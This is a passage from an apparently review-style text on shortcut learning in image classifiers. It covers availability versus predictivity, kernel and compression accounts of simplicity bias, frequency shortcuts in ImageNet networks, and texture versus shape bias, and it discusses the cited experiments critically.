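This definition fits the single pixel well, because a linear classifier can detect the pixel. It fits the blur less well, because the best boundary is curved even in the Gaussian model of Sadasivan and colleagues. The blur might still be simpler than the objects, but nobody can count the pieces in the boundary between birds and ships. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make a related criticism in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They argue that earlier researchers had to use partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature, and they supply a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

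Gradient descent may not be the only source of the preference for easier cues. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, summarise work by Teney and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions even before training.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that many earlier experiments had mixed. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They built datasets in which they could change each one independently:

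1. Choose a label y, either +1 or −1.
2. Draw a value for a core feature and a value for a shortcut feature, each from a bell curve centred on the label's side of zero. The further the centre is from zero, the more often the value's sign matches the label. A distance of 1.28 standard deviations gives a predictivity of 90%.
3. Assign each feature a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. Multiply the direction by the feature's value and by an amplification factor, and add the two results to get the input.

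Amplification makes a feature more available without changing how well it predicts the label. In some experiments, Hermann and colleagues also passed one feature through several random nonlinear layers to make it harder to extract.

After training, the researchers tested the network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two feature values, including many in which the features disagreed. To measure shortcut bias, they scored how closely the network's decisions followed each feature and subtracted the score of the statistically best classifier. They subtracted this score because some use of the shortcut is justified when it carries information of its own.

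When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on whichever was amplified more. With enough amplification, they relied more on a shortcut than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was less predictive. The bias increased with the number of layers. Linear networks had little bias, but it appeared in networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

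The linear result seems to conflict with the two-feature example and with the experiments of Puli and colleagues, but the data and the loss differ. In the example, the features always agree, so nothing in the data corrects a model that relies on one more than the other. Hermann and colleagues used features that often disagree and trained with squared error, which gives a linear model a single best solution on such data. Rescaling a feature only rescales its weight in that solution, and with enough training a linear network should reach the solution whichever feature it learns first. The claim that linear models have no shortcut bias is therefore too broad.

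Hermann and colleagues also derived the contrast mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. For ReLU units, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its centre from zero. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28 and one that is right 70% of the time has μ = 0.52, so the less reliable feature should dominate once its amplification is about 2.4 times the other's. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

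One test of availability in images showed ResNet-18 pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied more on the circle as it got larger. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network preferred it even if its colour was less predictive. In composite photographs of birds on land or water, the background influenced ResNet-18 more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or turning it grey made the network rely more on the bird.

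A single pixel can still be an easy shortcut, even though these results run against the idea that networks prefer small, local cues. The marked pixel is always in the same place for its class, whereas the circle and the square were in random positions. Its change in brightness is also very large, and Hermann and colleagues count a feature's magnitude as part of amplification. The only real alternatives to the pixel are the features of the objects, which vary a great deal within a class.

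### Shortcuts as leading patterns of a kernel

The neural tangent kernel can be used to calculate what a network will learn quickly. For any two inputs, it measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. In the two-feature example, a step on one input changes the output for another input of the same class by an amount proportional to 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.01. The strong feature contributes 1 and the weak feature 0.01, the same 100 to 1 ratio as before.

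An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the data that training changes in size but not in shape. Its eigenvalue λ gives the speed. In a very wide network trained with squared error, the kernel stays nearly constant, and the error that remains in a pattern shrinks as

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

When the error in a pattern with λ = 1 has fallen to 1% of its initial value, about 95% of the error in a pattern with λ = 0.01 remains.

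Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, identify shortcuts with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues. They analysed a linear network trained on clusters of points, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. Directions that point towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. They also influence the output more after training has finished. When the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the size of the weight given to cluster k is

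$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2}$$

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k is its centre and σ² is the average variance within clusters.

Suppose two clusters hold 95% and 5% of the data and both centres are at distance 1 from the origin. With a variance of 1, their weights are 0.49 and 0.05, so the large cluster dominates. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are 0.999 and 0.98, and the imbalance almost disappears. So a shortcut's lasting influence depends on both how many examples have it and how much the examples vary.

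This doesn't contradict the linear result of Hermann and colleagues. The formula describes the best linear solution for the training data, and that solution relies on the larger cluster. Hermann and colleagues subtract the best classifier's reliance before they report a bias.

Lim and colleagues also question how much the tendency to maximise margins contributes to shortcut learning. They show that with a very strong penalty on outputs, the logistic loss gives the same boundary as squared error. That boundary can still depend heavily on the shortcut, so controlling the margin does not fully solve the problem.

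In their experiments, Lim and colleagues estimated availability by measuring how closely a set of labels matched the kernel's leading patterns. They added a square patch to the corner of handwritten digits, mainly those from 0 to 4, and varied its width from one pixel to seven. Availability rose with patch size, so the single pixel was the least available of the patches they tried. This fits the ℓ2 calculation and again counts against a preference for the smallest possible cue.

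Their evidence from photographs is weaker. For the composite bird pictures, they used a pretrained ResNet-18's test predictions to work out which labels it seemed to have learned, then measured the availability of those labels. The shortcut labels match the network's behaviour partly because the researchers used that behaviour to choose them. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the shortcut labels' advantage in availability averaged 0.015 over five runs, with a spread of 0.045.

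Pretraining can reverse which of two cues is more available. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish cats from dogs when most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs were light. Starting from random weights, the network relied on colour, which was the more available cue. After pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true labels were more available and the network relied more on them. Availability therefore depends on the network's starting weights as well as on the image. This may help explain why pretraining weakened some unlearnable datasets, but it doesn't explain why the single pixel remained so effective.

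### The shorter description

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images that they already have. One way is to send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the information needed to correct its mistakes. The total length in bits is

$$L(p) + N \times \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\right]$$

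where L(p) is the length of the rule p, and the expectation is the average number of bits still needed per label. The account predicts that a network will learn the rule with the smallest total.

Suppose a rule based on colour takes 50 bits to describe and is right 75% of the time, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and is always right. With the colour rule, each label still takes 0.81 bits to encode, so the total for the rule and labels is shorter than with the shape rule up to about 2,400 images, and longer beyond that. If the colour rule were right 90% of the time, the crossover would be at about 4,200 images.

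If colour always predicted the class correctly, the change would never happen. Every image in One-Pixel Shortcut has its class's mark, so the account implies that a network would not learn the objects even if it were trained on more marked images. The same should hold for CUDA as long as the filters identify the classes almost perfectly. Marty and colleagues did not test either dataset.

They estimated the length of each rule by training networks on increasingly large datasets in which only one cue predicted the label, and adding up the excess loss until the networks had learned the cue. A "simple" cue is thus one that a network can learn from few examples. They then used these separate measurements to predict which cue a network would rely on when several were present. This avoids the circularity of using the measurements only to explain what networks learn from each cue alone.

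The task was to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In one test, colour predicted the correct class 75% of the time and digit shape always did. Small networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In another test, shape predicted the correct class 85% of the time, and a watermark in the last column of pixels showed which of two colour codes applied. To use the watermark, a network had to memorise 50 random patterns for each code. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes but switched to the watermark and colour when they had enough data, so more data made them less robust here.

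The watermark occupied a single column, but networks needed a lot of data to use it. A local cue can be hard to learn if it takes many forms. In One-Pixel Shortcut, by contrast, a network needs to learn only one position and colour for each class.

Across all the settings Marty and colleagues tested, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though the theory predicts an abrupt change. The method requires training many networks from scratch, so the researchers used only small, fully connected ones. It is unknown whether predictions could be as accurate for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs.

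### Distance from the starting point

Wu and colleagues explain why One-Pixel Shortcut works by how far a network's weights move during training. Networks with many more weights than they need tend to settle on a solution close to their starting weights. A network trained on clean images also classifies the marked ones correctly, so a good solution exists for the marked data. They argue that training doesn't reach it because a solution based on the pixel is closer to the starting weights.

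As evidence, they measured the distance between the current and starting weights of ResNet-18:

$$\|\theta - \theta_0\|_F$$

When training accuracy first reached 90%, the ℓ2 norm of the changes in all the weights was much smaller for the marked images than for clean ones. It was also smaller for images with error-minimizing noise than for clean ones.

But training accuracy reaches 90% much sooner on the marked images, so the network has taken fewer steps by then, which usually means a shorter distance whatever it is learning. Weight decay adds to the difference. With Wu and colleagues' initial settings, weights that the loss doesn't sustain shrink by about 18% in each pass through the data, so a network that needs more passes moves further from its starting weights. Comparing the distances after equal numbers of steps, and again at the end of training, would show how much of the gap remains.

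In the linear example, closeness and speed are two descriptions of the same thing. Reaching a margin of 5 requires a weight of 5 on the strong feature alone or 50 on the weak feature alone, so the strong feature's solution is both nearer and faster to reach. Any account based on learning speed would therefore predict a short distance at 90% accuracy, so finding one doesn't favour this explanation over the others.

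Another of Wu and colleagues' own experiments is hard to reconcile with a preference for the nearest solution. They first trained a ResNet-18 on clean images, but it still came to rely on the pixel when they trained it on the marked images. Such a network already classifies almost all the marked images correctly, so a good solution must have been very close to where the second round of training began. Large steps may have carried the network away from that solution, or the small remaining loss may have been enough to strengthen the pixel's influence.

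## Frequency cues in ordinary photographs

CUDA gives each class an artificial balance of coarse and fine detail. Classes of ordinary photographs also differ in this balance, since zebras have stripes and airliners often appear against a smooth sky. A network may therefore come to rely on a few spatial frequencies even when no one has planted a cue. The finding that neural networks learn low frequencies first, often cited in explanations of this reliance, concerns the frequency of a mathematical function rather than the frequency of detail in a picture.

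### From slow waves to fast ones

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to take a number between 0 and 1 and output the sum of ten sine waves at that point. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles over that range and the fastest completed 50. The network learned the slow waves first and the fast ones last, a tendency the researchers named spectral bias. This happened even when the slowest wave was a tenth the height of the fastest. Frequency mattered more than size here, unlike in the linear classifier with two features, where the larger feature always grew faster.

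Part of their explanation is that a ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces. To oscillate quickly, the function needs steep pieces, which require large weights, and large weights take time to grow. Random changes to the trained weights also damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones.

In a smaller example from *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a network learning sin(x) + sin(2x) first produces something close to sin(x). At x = 3π/4, its output at that stage would be about 0.71, while the target is −0.29. The Jacobi method, a standard way to solve equations by repeated correction, removes errors in the opposite order, from high frequencies to low ones. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) calls the slow fitting of high frequencies a significant challenge for networks that solve differential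 equations.

Networks do not always fit low frequencies before high ones. In an example from *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint* (2019), a network fits a wave of frequency 5 before one of frequency 1. The order depends on the target function as well as the network.

### The frequency of a rule and the frequency of a picture

Xu and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "frequency". Image frequency is the spatial frequency of detail in a picture. Response frequency, or function frequency, is the rate at which the network's output changes as the pixel values change. Spectral bias is a claim about function frequency only.

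The two can differ completely, as these invented rules show:

| Output of the rule | Image frequency of the cue | Function frequency of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness b | Zero | Low |
| sin(200πb) | Zero | High |
| Strength of a fixed pattern of one-pixel stripes | Highest possible | Low |
| Value of one fixed pixel | All frequencies equally | Low |

The second rule's output goes through a hundred cycles as the picture brightens from black to white, although the rule uses no detail. The third and fourth rules are weighted sums of pixel values, so their outputs change at a constant rate as those values change. Learning fine stripes or a marked pixel early can therefore be consistent with spectral bias.

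Image classifiers show a bias towards slowly changing functions. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with labels whose uncertainty varied as a sine wave of the image's ℓ2 norm. The networks learned slow waves almost immediately but failed to learn sufficiently fast ones in 250 passes through the data.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues then held the function frequency constant and varied the image frequency, by making the uncertainty depend on how strongly a chosen pattern of stripes was present. The network learned the uncertainty most readily when the stripes were broad. The researchers offer several possible reasons, which their experiment doesn't distinguish between. Photographs vary more in their coarse detail, so the training images cover coarse patterns better. Fine detail is also weaker in photographs, which may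 matter in itself. The convolutional design may also make coarse patterns easier to learn, whatever the data.

A network may also learn the amplitudes of a picture's waves (their strength) and their phases (their position) at different times. If a picture combines the amplitudes from a photograph of a snake with the phases from a photograph of a bird, people see a bird, because the phases determine where the edges are. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. During training, they also tested it on patches with the phases swapped between the two classes. At first, it did about as well on these as on normal patches, so it was using only the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches, because it had begun to use the phases too.

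Ricci and colleagues then removed the amplitude cue in two ways. When they gave every wave the same strength, learning started much later. When they gave both classes the amplitudes of one class, learning started sooner, although the amplitudes again carried no information about the label. The same happened with a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet. For a single artificial neuron with N inputs of equal strength, they proved that learning from phases alone takes on the order of N³ training steps, or about 17 million for 256 inputs. For inputs with the falling spectrum of photographs, they derived that the number of steps is nearly proportional to N, but did not fully prove it.

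These results make a class-specific blur look like an especially early cue, because it changes the amplitudes directly. Ricci and colleagues didn't test one.

### The most distinctive band

Classification differs from fitting a curve in that a network needs only enough information to separate the classes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, suspected that a network would therefore start with whichever frequencies separated the classes best. To test this, they divided the spectrum of a 32 by 32 image into four bands, from B1 (lowest) to B4 (highest), and generated four datasets. Each dataset has one special band and four classes:

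| Class | Frequencies in its images |
|---|---|
| C0 | The three other bands, plus a fixed set of diagonal waves that no other class has |
| C1 | The three other bands |
| C2 | All four bands |
| C3 | The special band only |

A ResNet-18 was trained on each dataset, and its performance on each class was tracked for the first 500 training steps. The network learned C3 first in all four datasets, including the one in which C3 contained only the highest frequencies. It usually learned C0, which had a fixed set of waves, next.

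High frequencies can thus distinguish the class that a network learns first, but the network may not have detected them. When B4 is the special band, C3 is also the only class without low frequencies, so a network could identify it by the absence of coarse detail. This would be consistent with a preference for low image frequencies. A dataset in which every class had the same low frequencies and only one had high ones would separate the two explanations.

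Wang and colleagues also removed two of the four bands from the test images. In two of the datasets, accuracy on C2 changed by only one percentage point for some pairs of remaining bands, even though C2 images contain all four. The network had evidently learned to recognise C2 from part of the spectrum.

The photographs came from ImageNet-10, a selection of ten ImageNet classes. At each frequency, a class's score is the number of other classes with a lower average amplitude minus the number with a higher one, so it ranges from −9 to 9. Zebras scored high at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds scored low across almost the whole spectrum.

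These two classes also stood out in the first 1,200 training steps, when the researchers tested a ResNet-18 on images with either the high or the low frequencies removed. The network's "zebra" predictions were correct more often than its predictions of other classes, and it recognized a larger share of the hummingbird images than of images from other classes. Wang and colleagues conclude that it learned both classes faster than the rest. The evidence for hummingbirds is weaker, because removing frequencies from any picture lowers its amplitudes and may make it look more like a hummingbird picture. This could lead the network to choose "hummingbird" too often, which would also make it recognize most of the hummingbirds.

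### Keeping 5% of the frequencies

An early advantage doesn't show what a network relies on after training. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a test for trained networks:

1. Remove one frequency from all test images of a class and measure how much the network's loss rises.
2. Repeat this for every frequency, and rank them by the rise in loss.
3. Keep the top 5%. These make up the class's dominant frequency map.
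4. Remove all other frequencies from the test images of every class, and see which images the network assigns to the class.

The true positive rate is the share of images in the class that the network still recognises. The false positive rate is the share of other images that it now assigns to the class. Wang and colleagues diagnose a frequency shortcut when both are high. For example, ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras from the zebra frequencies alone, but it also classified 53 of the 450 other images as zebras, up from one when the images were unfiltered.

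The table gives the true and false positive rates, in percent, for four classes. Each network has its own maps. The last three rows show ResNet-18 networks trained with augmentation. AutoAugment changes the images' geometry and colours, AugMix blends several altered versions of an image, and SIN replaces the textures of objects so that shape becomes more useful.

| Network | Accuracy, unfiltered | Airliner | Siamese cat | Zebra | Container ship |
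|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.0 | 8 / 0.4 | 80 / 3.6 | 80 / 11.8 | 54 / 18.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.2 | 54 / 22.0 | 42 / 4.0 | 16 / 4.9 | 70 / 22.9 |
| VGG-16 | 91.2 | 18 / 1.3 | 66 / 4.4 | 6 / 5.3 | 70 / 42.0 |
| With AutoAugment | 86.2 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 0.7 | 26 / 0.9 | 18 / 6.2 |
| With AugMix | 90.4 | 8 / 0.7 | 34 / 2.7 | 16 / 0.7 | 88 / 24.4 |
| With SIN | 91.6 | 46 / 12.7 | 98 / 54.7 | 6 / 0.2 | 6 / 6.2 |

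Larger networks didn't avoid frequency shortcuts. ResNet-50 relied less on the zebra frequencies than ResNet-18 but seems to have acquired a shortcut for airliners. ResNet-50 was also less accurate on ordinary images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Augmentation mostly moved frequency shortcuts from one class to another. AugMix weakened the shortcut for zebras and strengthened the one for container ships. SIN removed both but left a network that classified more than half of the other filtered images as Siamese cats. AutoAugment reduced all the true positive rates for the three classes where ResNet-18 had scored highest, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by about six points. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that other successful augmentation methods increased frequency shortcuts on the same kind of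 test. Altering only the low frequencies also increased them, possibly because the network then relied on the high frequencies.

A high false positive rate is ambiguous, however, because an image with only 5% of its frequencies looks unlike anything in the training data, and a network may assign most such images to one class. That would raise both the true and false positive rates even if the network doesn't use those frequencies on ordinary photographs. The plain ResNet-18's result for Siamese cats is easier to interpret. Its true positive rate was 80% and its false positive rate was under 4%, so the frequencies left in the images carry real information about the class, but Wang and colleagues don't count this case as a shortcut.

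They also tested whether shortcuts carry over between networks. They trained ViT-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet-10 and tested it with the maps from the SIN-trained ResNet-18. It recognised 82% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the container ships, with false positive rates of 22% and 25%. The cat result supports their claim that the transformer can exploit the same shortcut, but the ship result doesn't, because the ResNet-18 had recognised only 6% of ships from those frequencies.

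### When the stripes are missing

Unlike a planted pixel, stripes are a real feature of zebras, so a network that uses their frequencies is using relevant information. It makes mistakes when stripes alone are enough for it to predict "zebra". Wang and colleagues' network, for example, confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra.

Wang and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-SCT to see how such reliance affects the classification of new images. It replaces each of the ten classes with a related one, shown in seven styles such as cartoon, sketch and sculpture. Horses replace zebras, and the correct answer for a horse is "zebra". ResNet-18 gave that answer for 2 of 70 horses. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had learned the stripes instead of the animal's shape. But the choices also included "ox", and a person might also hesitate to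 label an unstriped horse "zebra".

ResNet-18 did better on fishing vessels, which replace container ships and have similar textures. It classified 43% of them correctly, compared with an average of 37% across all classes. Wang and colleagues argue that a shortcut can create a false impression of generalisation when the new images also contain it. They make the same argument about tabby cats, which replace Siamese cats, but ResNet-18 classified only 27% of those correctly. Its best result was 61% on fire trucks, a class for which they had found no shortcut.

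### A search through a thousand classes

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow, and it can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, replaced it with a search that narrows the spectrum in stages:

1. Divide the spectrum of a 224 by 224 image into 16 large blocks, and make 500 random selections that each contain about 60% of the blocks.
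2. Filter a sample of training images with each selection, and measure the network's loss on every class at the same time.
3. For each class, keep the selections with the lowest loss.
4. Divide the remaining frequencies into smaller blocks and repeat.

After six stages, the blocks are 2 by 2 and about 4.7% (0.6⁶) of the frequencies remain. The older method searched for frequencies whose removal did harm, while this one searches directly for a small set that is enough for recognition.

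On ImageNet-10, the search found sets that let ResNet-18 recognise 90% of oxen and 88% of airliners, compared with 2% and 8% for the older method. On ImageNet-1k, the standard thousand-class version, the search took about 220 hours on one graphics processor. The older method would have taken an estimated 8,500 hours, or almost a year, if its running time grew in proportion to the number of classes.

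The researchers count a class as subject to a shortcut if its true positive rate on the filtered images exceeds a threshold. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes qualify:

| Network | Over 10% | Over 30% | Over 50% | Over 70% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 183 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT, a compact convolutional transformer | 781 | 408 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

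Weak frequency shortcuts are common by this measure, but strong ones are rare. The search may have missed some shortcuts because Wang and colleagues (2025) chose settings that kept the running time manageable. Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 found different frequencies for the same class. The filtered pictures of aeroplanes all had strip-like patterns, but the strips ran in different directions. Each class may therefore have many sets of frequencies sufficient for recognition, and the network need not depend on any particular one.

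Another weakness of the count is that it no longer includes false positives. The only class above 90% for ResNet-18 was "window screen". The network recognised 66% of window screens in ordinary photographs and 94% in filtered ones. Wang and colleagues infer that it relied mainly on a few frequencies and had not learned other features of the class. But an image reduced to a few scattered frequencies is a pattern of overlapping stripes, which may resemble a mesh. Checking how often the network labelled other filtered objects as window screens would settle this.

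Recognition from few frequencies can also be a strength. Pictures filtered to keep about 22% of the frequencies look almost normal apart from some artefacts, so recognising them does not necessarily indicate a shortcut. ResNet-18 recognised more than half of these pictures in each of 642 classes. CCT had by far the highest share of shortcut classes, at 5%, but it was also more accurate than ResNet-50 on damaged images (57.73% against 48.85%), even though the two were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

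### Photographs, cartoons and sketches

Three further test sets show where relying on these frequencies helps or hurts. ImageNet-C contains ordinary test photographs with noise, blur, fog and other damage. ImageNet-R has cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 classes. Most of the frequency shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found corresponded to textures, which largely survive in damaged photographs but are mostly missing from drawings.

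On ImageNet-C, the networks were generally more accurate on the shortcut classes than on the others. On ImageNet-R, they were less accurate on the shortcut classes, and on ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy was similar for the two groups. The ImageNet-C result is weak evidence by itself because the networks also did better on the shortcut classes in ordinary photographs, so those classes may simply be easier. The lower accuracy on the same classes in ImageNet-R is harder to explain that way.

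The networks also withstood adversarial noise of up to 4/255 better on the shortcut classes. Wang and colleagues suggest that such faint noise barely affects textures. They also call frequency shortcuts a cause of the preference for texture over shape, though other researchers dispute how strong that preference is. Comparing groups of classes can't establish a cause, because the groups may differ in other ways, such as how much a cartoon of the object resembles a photograph.

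### Pictures without a shape

Texture defines the class of some images, such as slides of colon tissue or close-ups of gravel, which have no overall outline to recognise. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied such images, including tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images and trained new networks on what was left. Accuracy rose by up to 10%, which suggests that the removed frequencies were not useful for classification.

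On the ground images, ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over six training settings, rose from 69.0% with all frequencies to 76.8% with the four lowest frequency components removed. Removing only the lowest gave 76.0%, which is most of the gain. That component is the average level of each colour channel, which depends heavily on lighting and the camera. It is spread over the whole picture and has no fine detail, unlike a local pattern.

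Şirin and colleagues call a low-frequency cue a shortcut if accuracy improves when they train without the lowest frequencies, and if a network trained on the full images loses much more accuracy when they remove a low frequency from the test images than when they remove a high one. This is broader than the usual definition of a shortcut, because the network already does worse than it could on test images from the same source. Retraining without the cue is a stronger check than filtering images after training, since the new network can learn something else. But removing differences in lighting could help a network even if it hadn't used lighting to predict the class, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that the network relied on the cue.

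Fog provides further evidence because it mainly alters low frequencies. Networks trained on the full texture images lost as much as 70% of their accuracy when tested on images with light fog added. Training and testing without the lowest frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. The networks trained on full images lost little accuracy under a slight blur, which mainly affects high frequencies. Networks trained without the low frequencies sometimes did worse on blurred images because they depended more on the detail that the blur removed.

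The preference for low frequencies was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where removing them raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. It was stronger at low resolution. For the ground images, the share of accuracy that depended on the lowest component rose from 28% at 224 by 224 pixels to 47% at 56 by 56. Two vision transformers did worse without low frequencies on the fabric images, which include bodies and backgrounds because they show people wearing the clothes.

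Pretraining on large image collections reduced the problem for some networks. DINOv3, with 840 million weights, was about equally accurate on the ground images with and without the lowest few frequencies. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, lost accuracy sharply when the researchers removed those frequencies. On the tissue images, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch without the low frequencies reached 88% accuracy, only two points below Hibou-L, a network more than ten times its size and pretrained on tissue images.

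### Sensitivity as a measure of simplicity

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, use frequency to measure how strongly a network prefers simple functions. They take two images and gradually blend one band of frequencies from the second into the first, leaving the other bands alone. The sensitivity S is the total change in the network's output along the way, divided by the ℓ2 size of the change in the image. Their measure is

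$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{S_{\text{low}}}{S_{\text{high}}}$$

where the low band covers the bottom 25% of the frequency range and the high band the top 20%. A larger ratio is meant to indicate a stronger simplicity bias.

The test used CLIP networks trained further on CIFAR-10. Replacing the sharp corner of the ReLU function with a smooth curve should make a network's function simpler. As the curve was made smoother, the ratio for a ResNet-50 rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure, which blends whole images, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. A vision transformer had a ratio of 3.18 without this change.

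The best degree of smoothing depended on the task. For the ResNet-50, strong smoothing raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer, similar test sets from 90.74% to 92.05%, but lowered accuracy under a standard adversarial attack from 41.21% to 26.59%. Less smoothing worked better for photographs from wildlife cameras, which have finer detail.

The ratio measures a network's preference among image frequencies, not the simplicity of the function it computes. Chang and colleagues connect the two by arguing that using fine detail in natural images requires a rapidly varying function. That may often be true, but it isn't for a planted pixel. If a network's output were just the value of one fixed pixel, its ratio would be roughly 1, because changes of the same ℓ2 size in either band move a typical pixel by a similar amount. By this measure, the network would have a weaker simplicity bias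 than the ResNet-50, even though its rule is about as simple as possible.

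## Local detail, texture and whole shape in networks and people

A zebra's stripes are a texture as well as a narrow set of frequencies. They look much the same in any small patch of the animal, whereas its outline extends across a large part of the picture. If networks generally rely more on cues that fit into a small area, they should rely more on texture than on shape in ordinary photographs, which have no planted pattern. Researchers still disagree about whether networks do this, partly because their tests measure different things.

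### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture indicate different classes. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.) They used style transfer, which gives one image textures like those of another while keeping its main contours. Their best-known example is a cat with an elephant's skin, to which a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet assigned a 63.9% probability of being an "Indian elephant".

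The full cue-conflict test has 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and car. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score leaves out answers that match neither cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Here n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t is the number that match the texture. People scored 95.9%, while AlexNet (an early convolutional network) scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

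Changing the training images can make a network rely mainly on shape instead of texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the milder changes of distorting colours and adding noise and blur during training also greatly reduced texture bias, while random cropping increased it. Replacing convolution with self-attention, the mechanism in vision transformers, made no substantial difference.

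The score does not reflect how often a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet class instead of a shortlist, their answers matched the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. People also found the textures hard to identify. Agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of people's apparent preference for shape may therefore come from not recognising the texture.

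Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the cue-conflict test that shows each cue separately, using ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry. A ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The near-even score depends on the choice of classes, though, because classes with less distinctive shapes would have raised it.

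### Evidence from small patches

Small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs, whether or not ordinary networks rely on them. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 with many of the 3 by 3 filters reduced to 1 by 1. This change limits each output to a patch no more than 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet calculates the evidence for every class in each patch and averages it over the picture. It ignores where the patches are, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

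Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNets on both ordinary and repainted images. The table shows how often the correct class was among a network's top five predictions:

| Network | Patch, as share of image area | Ordinary ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.2% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 92.9% | 79.0% |

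Local evidence is thus nearly sufficient for classifying ordinary photographs, but much less so when textures are uninformative. Some of this evidence has little to do with the object. For example, BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

A "local" patch in these experiments can measure 33 by 33 pixels, which is slightly larger than a whole CIFAR-10 image and big enough to contain an eye or a beak. The evidence also comes from patches all over the picture. A preference for such patches is therefore quite different from a preference for small marks like a recoloured pixel.

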